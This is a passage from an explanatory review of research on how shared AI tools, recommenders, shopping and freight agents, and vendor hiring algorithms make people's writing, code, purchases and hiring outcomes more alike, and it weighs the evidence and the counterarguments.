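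Kosch and colleagues found a less clear pattern in 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied. On one measure, the stretch of text before words began to repeat was 19% longer in papers from 2024 to 2026 than in papers from the previous three years. However, this measures variety within each paper, and papers could still become more alike if they all adopted the same richer vocabulary.

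A more direct test is how often different papers share a four-word phrase. Between 2009 and 2020, 0.37 to 0.41% of four-word phrases appeared in at least two of 25 sampled papers. The share rose above that range in 2021, reached 0.45% in 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so it didn't start the rise, and the share fell when AI use should have been at its highest.

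Some shared habits also disappear once people notice them. "Delve," notorious as a sign of AI writing, rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in CHI papers in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then dropped to 0.06 in 2026. The drop resembles crowding that corrects itself, but "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 1.23. Kosch and colleagues also cite evidence that words typical of AI became more common in unscripted speech on academic podcasts, so people may pick up a model's vocabulary even when they aren't using the model.

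### Why almost everyone's seed is 42

Burtch looked for convergence in computer programs, where wording is easier to separate from approach. On Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, all entrants in a competition work on the same problem, and many publish their code. Burtch collected 61,565 public programs from 285 competitions between 2019 and mid-2026.

About two in five of these programs set a random seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator so that others can reproduce the results. Programmers mostly regard the choice of number as arbitrary. Many had long used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The share of seeded programs using 42 rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 1.2 points a month afterward, reaching 91.9% by May 2026.

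Sharing a seed is usually harmless. But if entrants use the same seed and the same function to hold back some of their data for testing, they all hold back the same part. If that part is unrepresentative, it will mislead them all in the same way.

Burtch then measured how similar the programs in each competition were, after masking the seeds and deleting the programmers' comments. One measure compared the words and word pairs in the code. The other used an embedding designed for code search, which places programs close together when they do similar things. To check both measures, Burtch made 25 test programs by combining five machine-learning methods with five ways of naming variables. The first measure grouped the programs by how their variables were named, and the second grouped them by machine-learning method.

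After ChatGPT's release, the average distance between programs' wording fell by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend. It started at about 0.78, so the total drop by mid-2026 was roughly 9%. The distance between the programs' approaches showed no statistically significant change. Variable names, libraries and routine steps such as loading and plotting data converged the most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. The pattern was the same among entrants who had used Kaggle before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

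Burtch's explanation is that the choices people delegate to the assistant converge on its defaults, while those they make themselves stay varied. An entrant may, for example, tell the assistant which algorithm to use but not specify the seed or the variable names. This explanation also fits the experiments on metaphors and stories, and a 2026 trial, cited by Burtch, in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing their ideas. But Burtch had only the finished programs, not the prompts, so the Kaggle data can't show what anyone delegated.

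The finding about approaches is also less certain than the one about wording. The 95% confidence interval for the average distance between approaches includes a fall of 0.0021 a month, which is faster than the estimated fall for wording. However, a second measure, which estimates the number of independent ways the programs differ, shows a clear narrowing in wording and rules out one nearly as large in approach. Competitions with more AI-written code did still have somewhat more similar approaches, but the association was about half as strong as for wording.

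Kaggle may also preserve variety unusually well, because entrants are competing and so have a reason to try something different. A programmer who only wants a bug fixed will let the assistant choose the approach.

### Do similar programs fail together?

During a Kaggle competition, entrants can see their scores on a public leaderboard, which uses part of the test data. The final ranking comes from a private leaderboard, which uses the rest. A program that has adapted to quirks of the public data will do worse on the private data, and if many entrants have made the same mistake, their scores will fall together.

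Across 129 competitions, Burtch found that scores fell further when the published programs were more alike. The difference came mainly from severe drops, which were about twice as common in the competitions with the most similar programs. The typical drop was no larger in those competitions than in more varied ones. We would expect this pattern if errors don't cancel out. Burtch measured the drops only among teams that had published no code, so no program counted toward both the similarity measure and the score drops.

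That doesn't show that AI caused the drops, or even that similarity did. The analysis compares different competitions rather than the same kind of competition before and after AI. Changes over time account for only 7% of the variation in how similar the wording was and 3% of the variation in how similar the approaches were. Most of the rest reflects differences between the tasks. A task with little data, for example, might leave few workable approaches and also make it easy to mistake a quirk of the data for a real pattern, even if nobody used an assistant.

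### Have scientists' topics narrowed?

People can use different words and methods but still all work on the same few questions. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans studied this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Abdulhai and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that paper, report that using AI increased individual scientists' output and citations three- to fivefold, while scientists as a whole studied a narrower range of topics.

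The individual gain may be overstated, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The finding also concerns AI tools in general, so it doesn't show that assistants are suggesting the same topics to everyone. Delegation may have little to do with the convergence, because scientists who choose every topic themselves can still move toward questions with plenty of data, where AI helps most. If many scientists do this, their topics will converge.

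### Which layers converge?

| Layer | Main finding | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | More alike in experiments, in code and across large collections of text, but with a mixed picture at CHI | Fairly strong |
| Structure | Links between paragraphs become much more uniform, while depth of argument depends on the instruction | Limited: one simulation with no student users |
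| Ideas and approaches | More alike when the AI supplies them, with little sign of change when people do | Good in short experiments, limited in real work |
| Topics | Narrower across science as its use of AI grows | Suggestive, and not specific to writing assistants |

If Burtch is right about delegation, people's ideas could also become more alike. Ideas have stayed varied where people kept choosing them, but people who give an assistant a whole task, with no plan or method of their own, let the model choose the ideas too.

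## Do shared recommenders and AI shopping agents make people's choices more alike?

In most simulations, and in a large test at a real shop, common recommenders steered people toward the same popular items, even though a recommender can give every user a different list. They usually did not narrow the range of items that each person bought. The result depends partly on what people would have used instead of the recommender. AI agents that choose on a person's behalf make much more similar choices than people do, and in a simulated freight market this similarity drove up prices.

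### How a recommender learns from its own suggestions

The most common recommender in online shops is the collaborative filter. It finds people whose past choices resemble the user's and suggests what those people chose, as in Amazon's "customers who bought this item also bought" panel. Shops regularly retrain the filter on new purchases, some of which happened only because of its earlier suggestions.

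A small example has three customers and four items, A to D. The filter finds everyone who shares at least one item with a customer and suggests another item that those people own. Each customer accepts the suggestion. The overlap between two people is the number of items they both own divided by the number that at least one of them owns.

| | Ana | Ben | Cho | Average overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
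| Start | A | A, B | B, C | 28% |
| After the first suggestions | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C | 78% |
| After the second suggestions | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | 100% |

At the start, nobody who shared an item with Ana owned C. She gets it in the second round only because of what she and Ben accepted in the first. Nobody owns D, so the filter never suggests it, however much Ben might like it.

All three customers now own more items than before, so each may feel that the shop has broadened their tastes. But suppose that, left alone, they would have bought just as many items, and Ana would now own A, C and D, Ben A, B and D, and Cho A, B and C. Any two of them would then have in common only two of the four different items they owned between them.

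The loop can also pick the wrong winner. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, model a group of similar customers who choose between two products, where the recommender always suggests whichever has sold more. If a fraction p would choose the first product unaided, and customers accept a suggestion with probability r, then the chance that the next customer buys the first product is

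p(1 − r) + r if it is ahead, and p(1 − r) if it is behind.

With p = 0.6 and r = 0.3 (invented values), the first product gets 72% of sales once it is firmly ahead but only 42% once it is firmly behind. A few chance early sales can therefore make the product that fewer customers prefer the lasting best-seller. If 80% of customers preferred the first product, it would get at least 56% of sales even when behind, so it would always recover.

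### One person's range and the differences between people

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, split variety into two parts. Imagine placing every song on a scale of genres from 1 to 9. If everyone listens to the same number of songs, then

total variance = variance of people's averages + average variance within each person.

Suppose one person listens to songs at points 1, 2 and 3 on a scale, and another to songs at 7, 8 and 9. Their averages are 2 and 8, so the variance between them is 9, while the variance within each person is 0.67. If a recommender moves both of them to 4, 5 and 6, the variance between them falls to zero. The variance within each person is still 0.67, so neither could tell from their own listening that the difference between them had disappeared.

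The simulation by Anwar and colleagues produced much the same pattern. A thousand users each chose one item per round for 100 rounds, based on a rough impression of its quality and genre and a signal from the recommender. Recommenders that learned from past consumption made users' average choices more alike, while the range of items each person chose barely changed on average. The choices of users with unusual tastes shifted most, because the data came mostly from people with mainstream tastes.

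Each person can choose a wider range of products while the population's choices become more concentrated. Fleder and Hosanagar simulated 50 customers choosing among 50 products, first without recommendations and then with them. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all products sell equally and close to 1 if a few products account for nearly all sales.

| What customers saw | Gini coefficient of sales | Different items bought per person |
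| --- | --- | --- |
| No suggestions | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Standard collaborative filter | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Filter that marks down popular items | 0.74 | 1.83 |
| List of the top five sellers | 0.85 | Not given |

With the filter that gave popular items less weight, people bought a wider range of items but tended to discover the same ones. Sales became slightly more concentrated on average, although they became less concentrated in 17% of the runs.

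The table's last row supports the view that the worry is overstated. Without a recommender, many people would follow a best-seller list, which concentrates sales more than either filter does.

### Tests on real customers

Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analyzed an experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, the site randomly assigned 1.14 million visitors to see no suggestions, suggestions based on what similar customers had viewed, or suggestions based on what similar customers had bought. Both kinds of suggestion made sales more concentrated across product categories, and those based on purchases had the larger effect. Niche products sold more than they did without suggestions, but popular products gained even more, so the niche products' market share fell.

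Individuals did not buy a narrower range of products, but that part of the test was weak because most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks. Lee and Hosanagar also looked at which products people bought together, and concluded that suggestions led similar customers to explore the same new products.

The experiment may understate what happens when everyone sees the suggestions. The filter learned from the whole site's data, but about 77% of the visitors in the experiment saw no suggestions, so most of the new purchases it learned from were not influenced by it. The experiment also lasted only two weeks, which left little time for purchases influenced by the suggestions to affect later suggestions.

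An experiment at the music service Spotify, reported in Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, had a different result. It compared podcast suggestions tailored to each user with suggestions of generally popular podcasts. Tailoring narrowed what each person listened to but made listeners differ more from one another. The two results are compatible because the retailer's control group saw no suggestions, while Spotify's saw popular ones. As in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, a personalized recommender can reduce variety compared with no suggestions and increase it compared with a shared list of hits. The change in listening also spread to parts of the Spotify app outside the experiment, so suggestions may influence what people later choose for themselves.

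### Are people worse off?

Good recommendations would make people's choices somewhat alike, since people with the same tastes should often choose the same things. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt's *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) therefore compared ordinary recommenders with an ideal one that knew exactly how much each of 100 simulated users would enjoy every item. When the ordinary recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly more similar than under the ideal recommender, then returned to its level. When they retrained at every step, similarity kept rising above that level without making users any better off. The users who lost the most enjoyment were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbor's.

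Part of this result depends on how users are paired for comparison. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person whom the recommender currently judged most similar. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, rebuilt the simulation and at first paired users by their true tastes, a difference of one line of code. With that pairing, two of the recommenders made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. Both ways of pairing are reasonable. However, Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids choosing between the two measures of similarity, and still found users more alike than under the ideal recommender.

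Retraining doesn't always cause the similarity. In one setting simulated in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender that learned from randomly sampled data made users more alike than one that learned from its own past suggestions.

When recommenders make people's choices more alike, they may also improve the quality of what people choose. In the simulation by Anwar and colleagues, recommenders that learned from past consumption led users to items that were of higher quality but suited their tastes less well. This loss of fit is small for users with mainstream tastes and larger for those with unusual tastes.

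Fleder and Hosanagar found that when a recommendation only tells people about products they hadn't known, they find products closer to their tastes and the shop sells more. If the recommendation also makes a product much more tempting, the shop still sells more, but customers sometimes pass over a product that would have suited them better. Even then, they may be glad to save time or to have seen the same film as their friends.

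### When an agent makes the purchase

With a recommender, the person still picks from the list, so their own taste can affect the final choice. A shopping agent can make that choice for them. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), systems such as Amazon's Rufus and ChatGPT's shopping feature first retrieve a set of products and then use a language model to select which to recommend. If the agent is also allowed to buy, the customer's taste affects the choice only through their instructions and any information the agent already has about them.

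*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock online shop. The models differed greatly in how often they chose a given product. Shoppers who use different agents might therefore buy different things, but a seller's sales would depend on which agents were popular. In a hypothetical example, if three equally popular agents picked a certain kettle 60%, 20% and 10% of the time, it would get 30% of sales. If everyone switched to the first agent, the kettle would get 60%, even if shoppers' tastes stayed the same.

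Sellers could also target a popular agent. A product description that exploited the agent's quirks would sway its choices for all of its users at once, whereas a misleading advertisement fools only some people.

Agents could also increase variety. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that they may search more easily than people and know more about what is on sale, which would intensify competition. A person who looks at ten kettles may miss a little-known one that an agent might find among a thousand. But agents might not choose that kettle, and they could all search through a thousand and still pick the same one.

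### Can agents differ when it pays to?

Similar choices are useful when people want to meet in the same place, and costly when they all want the same table at a restaurant. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether language models can tell these situations apart and act accordingly. They asked 301 people and 16 models twelve open questions, such as to name a city or a color. One group only had to give a valid answer. Another earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third for giving a different one. (The people could earn a dollar, while the models were merely told of a reward.)

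The table shows how often two randomly paired answers matched.

| Pair | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

When rewarded for differing, copies of the same model matched less than half as often as before, but still about seven times as often as people did. Match rates ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma3-27B, which hardly responded to the reward. Models that reason step by step before answering matched less often than those that don't.

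Two players who cannot communicate can avoid giving the same answer by being different from each other or by choosing at random. If both picked a letter of the alphabet at random, they would match one time in 26. Copies of a model start out the same, and language models are poor at choosing randomly. The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy of picking something obscure, but two copies following that strategy can settle on the same obscure answer. The models matched less often when they listed many answers and then picked one at random. A setting that makes a model's output more random also reduced matches, though the models still matched more often than people did.

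Ballestero and colleagues collected their data in November 2025, so newer models may do better. Naming a color is also very different from buying a washing machine. The evidence from more realistic settings is mixed. Ballestero and colleagues cite field evidence from Cao and colleagues (2026) that access to generative AI made behavior in cryptocurrency markets more alike. They also cite a 2025 bargaining study by Imas and colleagues, which found no more similarity when AI negotiated than when people did.

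### Fifty shippers and twenty carriers

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a trucking market that reacted to AI agents' choices. Each of 50 agents had one load to send every day for 30 days. Some agents prioritized cost, others reliability or another goal. Each saw the prices, sizes, specialties and customer ratings of 20 carriers and ranked its top three. The load went to the highest-ranked carrier with room, or went unserved if all three were full. Carriers that turned loads away raised their prices for the next day.

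On the first day, before they had any experience of the market, 14 to 37 of the 50 agents had the same first choice of carrier, depending on the run. The top three carriers together drew 79% of first choices on average. Agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favorite when they faced the same carriers.

Models agreed less in the mock shop, where different models favored different products, and somewhat less in the coordination game, where different models matched less often than copies of the same model did. This is probably because no color in the coordination game was better than another, so a model's answer reflected its own tendencies, whereas the favorite in one of the freight markets was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers. Each agent's choice of carrier was sensible on its own, so the result was crowding rather than a shared mistake.

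The crowding then partly eased. In one run, the favorite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12% as its price rose to the maximum allowed. Across the first five runs, the top three carriers had an average of 42% of first choices by the end of the month, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the favorite took longer to lose its share but ended up with about the same share. They conclude that the limit on each carrier's capacity spread the loads out, while prices determined how quickly this happened.

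Ratings had no detectable effect on concentration, which ended up about the same whether the ratings kept updating, stayed frozen, or were replaced by each carrier's true reliability. But a carrier's reliability had no effect on whether it delivered a load, so the agents lost nothing by ignoring it. Ratings might matter more in a real market.

The correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight and halved the shippers' net benefit. Only some of this money went to the carriers. When the agents could also see how much room each carrier had left that day, concentration fell from 46% to 29% (the 46% comes from a larger set of ten runs), and the shippers' benefit rose from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit. The combined benefit to shippers and carriers also rose, from 0.63 to 0.76, because carriers took loads that would otherwise have gone unserved. The agents' similar preferences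 had therefore caused waste, and they did much less damage once each agent could see where the others had already booked.

Shippers benefited less when their agents saw longer lists of carriers, whichever company's model they used. When each agent saw a random selection of ten carriers or fewer, those built on OpenAI's model could not all pick the same one, and the top three carriers' share stayed at or below 31%. When the agents saw all 20 carriers, that share reached 43%. Concentration depended more on the model. The top three carriers' share rose to 51% with Google's model but stayed between 25% and 31% with Anthropic's, however long the list was.

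The agents still behaved very differently from a perfectly shared tool. About nine in ten loads got a carrier with the agents, but only 23% did when every shipper ranked all 20 carriers by one fixed formula. The language models' differing priorities and slight randomness prevented most of that drop.

Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day agreement as an upper bound, because all the agents received nearly identical instructions, whereas real companies would write their own. The study also had no human shippers for comparison. People choosing among the same 20 carriers might also have chosen the same bargain, so the study shows how similar choices can affect a market without showing how much of the similarity comes from using AI.

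Crowding also gave newcomers a chance that item D never had. One highly reliable carrier began with a poor rating based on only four reviews, but it served 81 loads in the month because the popular carriers were full or had become expensive. Its rating ended close to its true reliability. A song or a film never fills up, and its price seldom rises with demand, so listeners and viewers have no similar reason to choose one that nobody has tried.

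## Is the result worse when all employers rank applicants with the same algorithm?

Jobs fill up, as the freight carriers did. If every employer ranks the applicants in the same order, only one can hire the top applicant, and the others have to hire from further down the list. So as long as the number of jobs stays the same, a shared algorithm doesn't put more people out of work. It can change who gets the jobs, and in some models it leaves every employer with slightly worse hires. In real hiring data, one vendor's algorithms rejected the same people more often than would happen by chance, but the data don't show whether those people were good applicants.

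A few vendors serve many employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue.

### Two firms and three applicants

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person. They value the same qualities but can't see an applicant's true worth. Each firm ranks the applicants either by its own judgment or with an algorithm that both can use. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes than either firm's judgment, but it makes the same ones for both firms. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest applicant in its ranking who is still available.

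In one version of the model, the probability of a ranking with d pairs of applicants in the wrong order is proportional to φ^(−d), so a higher φ means a more accurate ranking. In an invented example, three applicants are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. The firms' own judgments have φ = 2 and put the best applicant first 57% of the time. The algorithm has φ = 2.2 and does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average worth of the person a firm hires.

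| | Rival uses its own judgment | Rival uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses its own judgment | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

Each firm hires better people with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore use it and, as in the race for height, end up worse off. They average 123.9, when they would have averaged 124.1 if neither had used it.

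The harm from sharing an algorithm comes from the second hire. When the firms judge separately, the best applicant goes unhired only if both firms independently prefer someone else, which happens 11.6% of the time. When both firms use the algorithm, the best applicant goes unhired whenever its single ranking puts them last, which happens 12.4% of the time. The firms would do best, averaging 125.4 between them, if only one used the algorithm, but the other would then have a reason to switch to it.

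The loss in this example is only about 0.2%, and it depends on the algorithm being only slightly better than the firms' own judgment. If the algorithm's φ were below about 2.14, a firm whose rival used it would do better to keep its own judgment. Above about 2.22, the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for the shared mistakes, and at φ = 3 each firm averages 130.8. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4%, and another with three firms in which each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

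They also prove that when mistakes follow this pattern, however good the firms' own judgment is, there is always a more accurate algorithm that both would choose to use even though it would leave both worse off. Other patterns of mistakes give different results. In one standard model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In a simulation with 15 applicants and a different kind of error, a firm did better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

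### What happens with many firms?

The advantage of separate judgments can be much larger when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which each firm scores every applicant, and the score is the applicant's true value plus a random error. An applicant gets the same error at every firm if the firms share an algorithm, but independent errors if they judge separately. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. At the resulting cutoff, accepted offers exactly fill the jobs.

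Suppose applicants' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and 25 firms have jobs for half the applicants. The model then gives these chances.

| Applicant's true value | Any job, shared algorithm | Any job, separate judgments | First-choice job, separate judgments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 90% | Nearly 100% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 4% |
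| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 0% |

With separate judgments, an applicant gets a job if the best of their 25 scores is above the cutoff. The best of 25 scores rarely puts a weak applicant ahead of a strong one, whereas a single score often does. Although the firms exchange no information, the people they hire have an average value of 0.749, almost the same as the 0.75 they would get if they could see true values. Under the shared algorithm, the average is 0.667.

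In this example, half the applicants go without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. All the jobs still have to be filled, so a shared algorithm lowers the cutoff from 0.96 to 0.50, which makes up for applicants having fewer chances to clear it.

Successful applicants are better off with the shared algorithm, because anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them and can take their favorite job. The "any job" column for the shared algorithm therefore also gives the chance of getting a first choice. An applicant with a value of 0.9 would have to weigh near-certainty of some job under separate algorithms against a 90% chance of their favorite under the shared one.

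Separate judgments also favor people who apply more widely, because each extra application is another chance at a lucky score. Under the shared algorithm, extra applications don't help. Peng and Garg note that in American college admissions in 2021–22, students who sent at least 15 applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. In the model, all firms want the same people. If firms differ in whom they want, a shared ranking would probably do worse, since it gives less weight to what makes someone suit a particular firm.

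### The case against rejection everywhere

Even if the number of jobs is fixed, it may still be unfair for one algorithm to decide who misses out. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) point out that human recruiters disagree. Firms have different needs, some are more prejudiced than others, and two managers with the same prejudice may still interview different people. An applicant whom one firm misjudges can therefore try another, but this doesn't help if every firm uses the same algorithm.

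The case against a shared algorithm is strongest at the screening stage, because sharing one can reduce the number of applicants recruiters consider, even though the number of vacancies stays the same. Imagine that 100 people apply to the same ten employers, which have one vacancy each, and each employer's software passes half the applications to a recruiter. If the employers share an algorithm, their recruiters all read the same 50 applications, and nobody reads the other 50. If the ten algorithms choose independently, the chance that nobody reads a given application is about one in a thousand.

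Ten rejections may also do more total harm if one person gets them all than if ten people get one each. Someone rejected everywhere is more likely to be unemployed for a long time, which uses up savings, damages health and makes employers less willing to interview them.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that exclusion by every employer is a problem even when the people excluded share no race, sex or other social group. Discrimination law would then offer them little help. In a later manuscript, Creel argues that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject the arrangement if a cheap alternative would let more of them through.

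Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a case from Cathy O'Neil's book on harmful algorithms. Kyle Behm kept applying for jobs without success, then learned that all the firms used the same algorithm. It had apparently detected a mental health condition and lowered his score because of it.

*Picking on the Same Person* acknowledges that some people must be rejected everywhere if applicants outnumber jobs, and that some should be, such as would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam. Its experiments gave mixed evidence on whether shared components cause shared failures. Models trained for different tasks on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different examples, although their error rates were nearly identical. Employers that buy from different vendors may therefore still make the same mistakes if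 the vendors share training data. But models adapted from one large image model to two tasks failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, so sharing a component may not guarantee shared mistakes.

### Four million job applications

Later, Toups and colleagues (2023) found homogeneous outcomes across deployed machine-learning models. But in their data the same set of models evaluated everyone, whereas job-seekers choose to apply to different employers.

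In the 2026 study, Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor that had job applicants play short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and the researchers think employers very probably rejected those.

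Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of failure, the figure would be about 3%. In the study's own comparison, which used each position's actual rejection rate, more people than expected also got no recommendation, however many applications they had made. The study's headline figure is that 4% of people who applied to exactly ten positions were recommended for none, but that is only about 21 of 522 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to just one position.

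Little of this happened because companies used the same model. Pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one company, but few people applied to two companies that used the same one. More likely, it happened because different models drew on the same game results. Pymetrics kept those results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application a person made through pymetrics in that time.

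Applying more widely would have helped. The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with results. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions connected to their actual choices through shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had decided independently. A recommendation only gets someone into the pool that recruiters consider, so getting an interview would take more applications.

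The study also compared success rates by race. American regulators treat a hiring process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. With all positions combined, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.84, which passes the test. When positions were tested separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed for Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. These numbers are incomplete because most people in the records gave no race. The study found a disparity at one vendor, but without a comparison it can't show that sharing the vendor caused it.

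For shared rejection, Bommasani and colleagues do offer a comparison with an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess of shared rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive to having one vendor judge everybody.

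The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The fictitious applicants had résumés designed to be equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, so even careful employers who shared nothing would tend to reject the same weak ones. The study did not measure how good the applicants were or how well the games predict performance. It shows that rejections clustered on the same people, but not how much of the clustering was error.

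### A defense of the shared algorithm

Manish Raghavan, who helped discover the two-firm trap, and the philosopher Brian Hedden have since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. They consider an extreme case in which algorithms make every hiring decision, reasoning that if this is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

Rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all, even when firms use the same ranking. If they hire in turn, the runner-up at one firm is at the top of the list for the next. A small example shows why sharing an algorithm need not make anyone more likely to miss out on a job. Three candidates, A, B and C, apply to two firms with one job each, and we know nothing about how the algorithms will rank them.

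With one algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C misses out in the two that put C last. With two algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings. C misses out in two ways:

- Firm 1 puts A first (two rankings) and Firm 2 prefers B to C (three rankings), which gives six pairs.
- Firm 1 puts B first (two rankings) and Firm 2 prefers A to C (three rankings), which gives six more.

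That makes 12 of 36, the same one-third chance as 2 of 6. C can miss out even after coming second in both rankings, if one firm ranks A first and the other ranks B first. Critics who count only the ways a shared algorithm can exclude someone overlook these cases.

In the example, every ranking is equally likely, so it can't show the effect of accuracy. When rankings are more accurate than chance, shared and separate rankings exclude different people. In the earlier case with φ = 2 for everyone, the best applicant would miss out 14.3% of the time with a shared ranking and 11.6% with separate ones, though exactly one person in three misses out either way.

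Hedden and Raghavan conclude that neither a shared algorithm nor a mix of separate ones is clearly riskier for whole groups. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, a shared one is certain to exclude that group, while separate ones may not, because they may be biased against different groups. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but separate ones still could through an unlucky combination of choices. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

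They aren't persuaded by the argument about human readers. An applicant whom the software screens out had a chance before applying, they say, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the championship when the season began. They concede that getting through the screen can bring confidence or interview practice, but say this often does little for someone who doesn't get the job. Their reply doesn't apply to an applicant whom a fixed algorithm would have rejected no matter what the applicant did. Hedden and Raghavan would answer that a sensible algorithm takes account of things people can change, such as education.

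A shared algorithm could leave the same people jobless every year, but so could separate ones. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 hires C. If both rankings reverse the next year, Firm 1 hires C, Firm 2 hires A, and B misses out again. If the firms had shared a ranking and it had reversed, the person ranked last in the first year would have got a job in the second. And if firms that judge separately are better at finding the strongest applicants, they may hire the same people each year.

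Hedden and Raghavan also discuss how applicants might try to raise their scores. A single algorithm used by every employer may encourage applicants to game it instead of improving their skills. But with several algorithms, an applicant might still pick one firm and game its algorithm. Averaging many scores into one would make gaming less rewarding, because a trick that raises one score barely changes the average, while real improvement raises every score.

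### Can one algorithm contain many opinions?

Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate judgments can give a market more information than one algorithm of similar quality. They doubt the advantage is as large as the models suggest, because real employers' errors overlap and don't fully cancel out. Recruiters tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with foreign accents, and algorithms often learn from similar data. Peng and Garg's result also reverses if very large errors are common enough. The highest of many scores then mostly reflects luck, and with enough firms, hiring becomes random.

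Their main answer is to combine the separate judgments into one algorithm, known as an ensemble. If 25 firms' scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of the average score has a standard deviation of 0.1. Every firm could then use the information in all 25 scores instead of only its own. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, ensembles gave the best selections, separate judgments were close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm was worst.

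However, to build an ensemble from the opinions of hiring managers at many firms, somebody has to collect those opinions, which may defeat the purpose of buying an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may be impractical. They expect competition to help, because a firm that learns something new about applicants can hire good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. An ensemble also still produces a single ranking, so although it mistakenly excludes fewer applicants, those it does exclude still have no other employer to turn to.

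The objection they find most compelling is that a hiring algorithm may never get the data to show that it has underrated someone, just as the recommender never suggested an item nobody owned. Suppose 60% of graduates from a new training course would do well in a job, but the algorithm has results for only five of them. There is a 32% chance that at most two of the five succeed. The algorithm may then stop recommending the course's graduates, which would cut off the data needed to correct its estimate. If five firms each learned separately from five graduates of their own, the chance that all five firms would start this badly would be only 0.3%.

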